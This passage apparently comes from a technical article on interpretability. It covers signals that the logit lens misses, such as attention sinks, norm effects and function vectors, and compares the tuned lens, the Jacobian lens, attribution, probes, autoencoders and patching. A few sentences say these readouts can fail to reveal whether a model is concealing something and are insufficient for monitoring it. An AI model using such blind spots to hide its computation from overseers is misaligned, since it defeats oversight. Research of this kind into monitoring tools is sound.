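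Garcia tried to detect the conversion with the tuned lens, training a linear map from each layer's state to the final state and then applying the original digit rows. This did no better than chance (25% for four possible counts), while the plain lens reached 45.8%. But the map is trained to reproduce the final state, so if that state leads to the wrong digit, a perfect map will too. The test is therefore weak evidence about how the model transforms a count when it answers correctly.

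### When later layers overwrite the answer

Some counting errors happen because a late layer replaces a correct number with a wrong one, and the logit lens can show this directly. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how often a letter occurs in a word, such as "i" in "distribution". The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most of the models did little better than guessing. But probes at the last token of the word recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers.

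Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track how much more probability the model gave its wrong answer than the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 9 percentage points in the attention heads of the last layer and by another 8 in its MLP. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounted for nearly all of the growth. They conclude that these components suppress the right answer.

That may overstate it, because they included only prompts that the model got wrong. On such prompts, the wrong answer must pull ahead at some point. The gap could grow because the late layers strengthen a weak early preference for "1", without anything acting specifically against the right answer. Their patching experiments do offer some independent support for the claim. They copied activations from one prompt into another with a different answer, and copying the output of one last-layer head in Qwen2.5-3B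 made the result worse.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces wrong counts of repeated tokens to individual MLPs 85 to 93% of the way through the network. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the leading number changes from "12" to "8" at the MLP in layer 14.

The dark subspace isn't needed to explain such a switch, since the number is visible before and after. But it could still help trigger the MLP that writes the wrong number. To test this, one could remove the dark part of that MLP's input and check whether the MLP still writes the wrong number. Neither study separates dark from visible directions when tracing the wrong answer.

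### Vectors that steer a model without naming the answer

A *function vector* is a direction that makes a model perform a task when added to the residual stream. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) made function vectors by averaging last-token states over 15 inputs that demonstrate a task and subtracting the average over 15 inputs without demonstrations. The twelve tasks included naming a country's capital, forming a past tense and giving a word's first letter. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

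Nadaf counted steering as successful if it gave the right answer in more than 10% of cases. The lens succeeded if, at its best layer, the right token was among the top ten in more than 10% of cases. The 72 combinations of task and model fell into these groups:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

For capitals in the base Llama model, steering reached 88.0% and the lens 5.6%. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, the figures were 96.0% and 4.7%. Nadaf concludes that function vectors can act through pathways that the lens cannot detect.

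But these figures come from different runs of the model. The lens decoded states from runs without the function vector. If the vector causes the model to retrieve the answer, we have no reason to expect the answer in those states.

Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, which is a fairer comparison. For capitals in the base Llama model, the right token was then among the top ten in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer. This is strange because the lens gives the model's actual next-token prediction at the last layer. If the steered model answers correctly 88% of the time, the right token should appear there.

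The scoring is a likely explanation. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, whereas the lens counted as correct only if it showed the answer as the very next token. The model may have been about to write another word first, or the test may have checked for "Paris" when the model was about to write the separate token for "Paris" with a space in front. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering did make answers readable through the lens, raising its score for the colours of objects from 1.2% to 91.8%.

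Nadaf also projected the function vectors onto the vocabulary. The top tokens were mostly unrelated fragments, even for vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy. For a task like naming capitals, the same vector has to work for France and Japan, so it can't favour "Paris" or "Tokyo". It has to encode something like an instruction, which later layers apply to the country in the prompt. The vector for first letters comes closest to a readable instruction, since about 82% of its top tokens in the base Llama model are single characters.

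Nadaf tried a restricted tuned lens to check whether the logit lens fails only because layers use different coordinates. It barely closed one of 14 gaps (this analysis counts 14, not 10), raising the first-letter figure for the instruction-tuned Llama from 4.7% to 12.8%. But this tuned lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, not undo a rotation that mixes them, so the main form of the objection remains open.

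A small neural network trained to read the answer closed five of the ten gaps. In the instruction-tuned Gemma model, it ranked the correct first letter in its top ten in 91.2% of cases, compared with 8.1% for the lens and 34.6% for an identical network trained on shuffled answers. However, the network may work out the letter itself from the word's identity, which the state certainly contains, so the model may not have computed the letter at that point.

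Nadaf suggests that some of these function vectors work through a subspace orthogonal to W_U. An incoherent list of words can't establish this, because sorting the logits produces a top fifty for any vector, however small the logits are. The spread of the logits would be more informative, since it should be much smaller for a dark vector than for a random vector of the same length. A causal test would split each function vector into its dark and visible parts, scale them to equal length and steer with each separately. Nadaf's main analysis includes neither test, so these vectors could be dark, visible or a mixture of both.

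## Which tools detect what the logit lens omits?

Only experiments that change a hidden state can prove that a model uses a dark signal. Other tools can detect such a signal or put part of it into words, but each is likely to miss something. To compare them, we need to define a readout that misses nothing.

### A test of completeness

A readout is *complete* if any two states that it shows as alike have the same effect on everything the model does later. Write R for the readout, h and h' for two possible states at the same layer and position, and F(h, c) for the rest of the model's computation in context c, including its predictions at later positions. A complete readout satisfies

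if R(h) = R(h'), then F(h, c) = F(h', c) for every c

The logit lens fails this test when people look only at the top few words, as they ordinarily do. Exact logits would also reveal dark components, since W_U has full column rank. But even exact logits fail the test, because the final normalisation removes the state's length and gives h and 2h the same readout. The next block also reads a normalised copy, so it adds the same vector to both states, which changes the direction of h more than that of 2h.

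In the toy vocabulary of three tokens, the lens gives the states (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) identical probabilities, with A as the top token. If the next layer adds (0, 1.5, 0), the raw logits of A and B become 1 and 1.5 for the first state, but 2 and 1.5 for the second. The top token is now B for the first state and still A for the second.

A sink vector fails the test because it affects other positions through its key. If we replace the dark vector at the BOS token with another dark vector of the same length, the readout at BOS hardly changes. But the new key no longer matches the queries of the heads that use the sink, so the damage appears at other positions. A context signal fails in a similar way. If we replace the dark component of a word in a passage with another of the same length, the readout at that word stays the same, but a later attention head may no longer attend to the word.

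No layers follow the last one, so the logit lens applied there gives the model's actual probabilities. These include the full effect of a norm signal from that layer, but they don't show what caused the effect. For norm signals, we therefore need a tool that can explain a change in confidence.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects each layer's coordinates before applying the unembedding:

tuned(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

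Training chooses the tuned lens's matrix A_l and vector b_l so that its output distribution matches the model's final distribution at the same position. Belrose and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* because the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens produced interpretable predictions before layer 21, but the logit lens did not.

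In principle, the tuned lens's map A_l can rotate a dark direction into one that affects the logits. But training rewards this only if it helps predict the next token at that position. At BOS, the state is the same for every prompt, so the tuned lens can learn only one fixed prediction there. The training objective doesn't measure how strongly other positions attend to BOS, so it doesn't train the lens to reveal a sink. Nor does it train the lens to reveal a context signal that only later positions use.

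The tuned lens can also show the model's final output where the logit lens shows an intermediate step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to think of Mars to answer "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the later layers, but the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the bias b_l, which is the same for every input. An early readout can therefore look sensible without depending on the model's internal state.

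A lens's logits contain more information than its top words. *What do your logits know?* used the tuned lens to track the logits of two tokens, in effect "yes" and "no", at every layer. Classifiers using only these two series recovered much of the information about a picture in the hidden states, including details that the question hadn't mentioned, whereas a grid of top words would have shown almost none of it.

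### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, estimates what a small change in a hidden state would do to the model's final states, on average over many texts. A *Jacobian* is the matrix of slopes that relates small changes in one vector to the resulting changes in another. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues define, for each layer l,

J_l = E[ ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t ]

J-lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

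The average covers positions t and t' ≥ t in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens. If J_l is the identity matrix, the result is the ordinary logit lens.

A toy example without the final normalisation shows how this can reveal a dark signal. For the state (1, 0, 4), the logit lens gives A a logit of 1.04 and B a logit of 0. If the later layers always add half of the third entry to the second, the J-lens includes this step. It converts the state to (1, 2, 4) and correctly puts B first with a logit of 2. But if the later layers do this in only half of all texts, the J-lens uses the average slope of 0.25. B's logit is then 1, and A stays narrowly ahead even in the texts where the model goes on to predict B.

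Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken word the model needed to reach its answer. The J-lens ranked these words higher than the other two lenses did in every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. On questions with several steps, removing the J-lens's directions changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. So the J-lens is better at finding directions the model uses, at least when a single word names the content.

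It is still poorly suited to sinks. Although the calculation includes effects on later positions and by default lets attention weights change, the slope at a sink is tiny. In LLaMA 2 7B, RMSNorm divides the first token's state by about 47.6, whereas the divisor for a state with entries of about 0.2 is well below 1. A small change at the first token therefore reaches its key at less than a hundredth of the usual strength, even though deleting the whole vector ruins the model. A sink also favours no particular word, so a list of words may not reveal it.

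Averaging can also hide signals about a word's context. Suppose a dark component marks a word as coming after "Mr.", and a later head uses this mark to find the word and copy it. The same mark leads the model to predict "Smith" in one text and "Jones" in another. Averaging over many texts spreads this effect across many names, so the lens may show nothing useful about the mark even though it matters in every text.

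Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when the average slope is a good summary. Let f(h) be the average of the final states at the current and later positions. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, then

E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h, as in ordinary least-squares regression. The lens has two sources of error, because the true relationship is curved and real states are not Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, both errors are larger in earlier layers, which fits the J-lens's noisy readouts there. Massive activations probably make the second error worse, since such extreme values are far from Gaussian.

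Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average. Building the lens from only the 10 to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians made it better at finding intermediate concepts. Some of these positions could be attention sinks, which would be worth checking.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

An informal replication in 2026 found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in GPT-2. The experiment used 60 new prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model predicted next. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, it did better at one of 23 layers, by a single rank (221 versus 220).

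This is weaker evidence against the J-lens than it seems. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had reported that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, which they attribute to its purpose. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. A second test, on the five tokens after the next one, was fairer, but the J-lens lost there too. The small number of texts used to build it, 30 and later 150, probably doesn't explain the losses, because on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a J-lens built from as few as 10 prompts beat the other lenses.

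The replication also tested a variant that kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l, to see whether a simpler structure would emerge. This J-lens appeared to do better at 7 of 11 layers, but its top-ranked token across the 60 prompts was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. The entries it kept came from two of the three coordinates in which GPT-2 is known to have extreme values. Common tokens score well on almost any text, so the lens improved its score by predicting them regardless of the content.

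Leaving out the first positions also helped. With none left out, the J-lens's typical rank for the right token in early layers was 8,320. It improved to 1,937 without the first 16 positions and to 408 without the first 32. GPT-2's massive activations can't explain the whole gain, because they occur only at the first token and the rank kept improving after that token was left out. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaving out early positions made no meaningful difference.

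The method does work on some smaller models. *J-Space*, an introduction published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, and Zahedi and colleagues obtained readable words from Gemma-3-4B. The failure may therefore be specific to GPT-2 or to the replication's measure of success.

The J-lens also barely detects some directions, because W_U J_l hardly responds to them. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens's word vectors occupy only a small part of the available dimensions, so the lens misses a great deal there. Even in later layers, a combination of up to 25 word vectors accounted for at most 10% of the variance of the hidden states. For example, the model can use the number of characters in a line to decide where to break it without that number appearing in the readout. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore don't consider the lens sufficient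 for monitoring a model.

### Attribution that lets the divisor change

Direct logit attribution misses norm signals because it holds the final divisor fixed, as experiments with entropy neurons have shown. The simplest remedy is to let the divisor respond. In the toy state (3, 0, 4), the third entry lowers the log-probability of A by 0.20 compared with the state (3, 0, 0). Different ways of estimating this effect give quite different answers:

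| Method | Estimated effect of the third entry on A's log-probability |
|---|---|
| Slope at the full state times 4, divisor fixed | +0.004 |
| Slope at the full state times 4, divisor free | −0.27 |
| Average slope between 0 and 4 times 4, divisor free | −0.20 |
| Removing the entry and recomputing | −0.20 |

If the divisor is held fixed, even the sign of the estimated effect is wrong. Letting the divisor vary corrects the sign, but a single slope still overestimates the effect because the slope changes along the path. Averaging the slopes over the whole path, a method called *integrated gradients*, gives the exact change here.

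An attribution can sum exactly to a model's output and still miss the role of a dark signal. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) uses a *detached Jacobian*, which treats attention weights, normalisation divisors and similar quantities as constants for a given input. This makes the network linear for that input, so the contributions of the input tokens sum to the actual output. But sinks matter because they affect the attention weights, and norm signals because they affect the divisors, so holding these quantities constant leaves both effects out of the attribution.

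Interpretability researchers often leave out the normalisation to focus on how components add up, as Zhang and colleagues note when they omit it from their own equations for the residual stream. This is harmless for many questions, but it matters when asking which tools detect what the logit lens omits.

### Probes, autoencoders and dark-norm ratios

A linear probe can read any direction of the hidden state, including the dark ones that the logit lens omits, but someone has to decide beforehand what to look for. A probe trained to recover the number of cats in a passage won't reveal that the state also contains the author's name. *What do your logits know?* points out that a probe shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it.

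Training one probe on the dark component and another on the same number of visible directions would show where a signal lies. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) divides a signal in a related way, starting with *distributed alignment search*, which looks for a subspace where exchanging states between two prompts changes the answer as expected. For numbers, the search used 32-dimensional subspaces in a model with 5,120 dimensions. The paper then rotated each subspace so that 9 directions carried its entire linear connection to the ten digit tokens, leaving the other 23 with none.

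These subspaces overlapped with the digit readout 47 to 62 times as much as random subspaces would. Yet most of their directions cannot directly change the digits' relative scores. Those directions aren't necessarily dark, since they may affect the scores of other words. The same method could compare a causal subspace with the dark subspace, although the directions would rarely separate as cleanly. With hundreds of dark directions, each of the 32 directions would probably be partly dark and partly visible.

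Sparse autoencoders don't need labels and have found dark latents in Gemma 2 2B. Projecting a dark latent onto the vocabulary doesn't reveal what it does, so it is better to look at the texts where it is active. An autoencoder may miss the attention sink altogether if its developers leave BOS out of the training data to keep the extreme values from dominating the error.

Detecting a signal and naming it are separate tasks, even in a model built to be easy to read. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports that 78% of the inputs to the units in the feed-forward layers respond clearly to particular contexts. But even with a tuned lens, only about half translate into a recognisable category of words. Abstract concepts are the hardest to name and become readable only in the last layers. The proportion may differ in ordinary models, but there is no reason to expect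 that every useful signal can be named.

The detector that needs the least computation is the share of a state's length that is dark, which takes one matrix multiplication and no training. Unusually high values would flag the BOS token in LLaMA 2 or a strong norm signal, and lower values have helped to predict answers that don't follow their source text. But the ratio doesn't show what the dark component contains. Two states can have the same ratio even if one's dark component is a sink and the other's carries information about the text.

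### Ablation and patching

Of these methods, only ablation and patching can prove that a model uses part of a state. *Ablation* deletes that part, and *patching* replaces it with the corresponding part from another run. If the model's behaviour then changes in a specific way that a suitable control doesn't produce, the model was using that part.

Deleting a component's output and replacing it with the output from another prompt test for different things. *Beyond Importance* (2026) formalises the difference by dividing the output into content that varies between prompts, a constant and a remainder. Replacement between well-matched prompts cancels the constant, so it isolates the content. Deletion sets the output to zero, which removes both. A sink vector is an extreme case of a constant, so only deletion shows that the model depends on it.

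Replacing a value with its average also leaves a constant signal almost intact. In LLaMA 2, a researcher who only replaced the massive activations with their averages would conclude that they don't matter, and one who only set them to zero might conclude that they carry detailed information about the text.

The length of the replacement matters too. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* rescaled each state to its original length after swapping its dark part, but this doesn't rule out a norm effect. If the new dark part is longer than the old one, rescaling the whole state shrinks the visible part, and the next normalisation can't undo that. Testing the direction of a dark signal alone requires scaling the new dark part to the old one's length before combining it with the visible part.

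The table compares what the tools can do for the three kinds of signal:

| Tool | Sink vector | Norm signal | Context signal | Names the content? | Proves use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | No | Shows the effect, not the cause | If it helps predict the next token | As single tokens | No |
| Jacobian lens | Unlikely | Shows the effect, not the cause | If it favours the same words in most texts | As single tokens | No, but suggests what to change |
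| Attribution with a free divisor | If attention weights can also change | Yes | If attention weights can also change | No | Estimates it for one input |
| Linear probe | Yes | Yes | Yes, with labelled examples | Only what the labels describe | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | After studying examples | No |
| Dark-norm ratio | Yes, if the sink is dark | Yes, if it is dark | Strength only | No | No |
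| Ablation or patching | Yes, by deletion | Yes | Yes, by swapping | Only roughly | Yes, with controls |

### In defence of the logit lens

The logit lens was meant to show how a prediction develops from layer to layer. Leaving out a sink is not an error for that purpose, because the sink vector at BOS is not an early version of the next-word prediction. Displaying it would make the grid harder to read without making it more accurate about the model's candidate next words.

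The lens also shows exactly what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing. This readout remains accurate when a dark signal is present, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of something else, such as what the model has computed so far.

The logit lens also has a good practical record. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found it "quite useful in practice", even though they were proposing a replacement and had reason to stress its faults. In the later layers, it revealed much of the same content as the J-lens. It also requires no training and no choice of texts, so less can go wrong.

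This defence is weaker for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the lens often fails to show plausible predictions. It also doesn't apply to people who use the lens to decide which components matter or whether a model is concealing something, because the signal they need to find may be one the lens omits.

### What a blank readout still tells us

If the logit lens shows no trace of the word "Paris" at layer 10, we can conclude that the model would not predict "Paris" next if it stopped at that layer. We can draw a stronger conclusion at the last layer, because the readout there is the model's prediction. If "Paris" has a negligible probability there, the model is very unlikely to produce it as the next token, though it may still produce it two tokens later or write it with a different token.

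As with the hidden counts, we cannot conclude that the state at layer 10 contains no information about Paris, or that the model computed the answer at the layer where the word first appears.

A nearly flat logit-lens distribution may mean that a large dark component is shrinking all the visible logits. High probability on meaningless words suggests instead that the state uses other coordinates or encodes something that isn't a word, as function vectors do. The distribution's entropy distinguishes these cases, but the top words alone don't.

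A component with a direct logit attribution near zero is not necessarily safe to remove. For example, the MLP that writes the sink vector in LLaMA 2 13B would look unimportant by this measure.

### A short checking procedure

A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about a computation from a logit lens readout could check for missing signals as follows:

1. **Save the numbers.** Keep the full logits, the entropy and the length of each state, not just the top words. Look at BOS and other heavily attended tokens separately.
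2. **Measure the dark share.** Fold the gains into W_U, centre it and compute its singular vectors. Compare the dark share of the state's length with the chance level, √(k/d) for k of d directions, and try more than one cut-off.
3. **Delete and swap.** Test both, first at BOS alone and then everywhere else. Match the length of the replacement to that of the original, and use other directions with changes of equal length as a control. Measure the specific ability in question as well as the average loss.
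4. **Find the route.** Repeat the intervention with the attention weights held fixed, and then with the normalisation divisors held fixed. If the effect disappears in the first case, the signal works by changing where heads attend. If it disappears in the second, it works through the norm.
5. **Name the content last.** Train probes on the dark and visible parts separately, or study the texts where an autoencoder latent is active. Then change the proposed signal and check that the model's behaviour changes as the name predicts.
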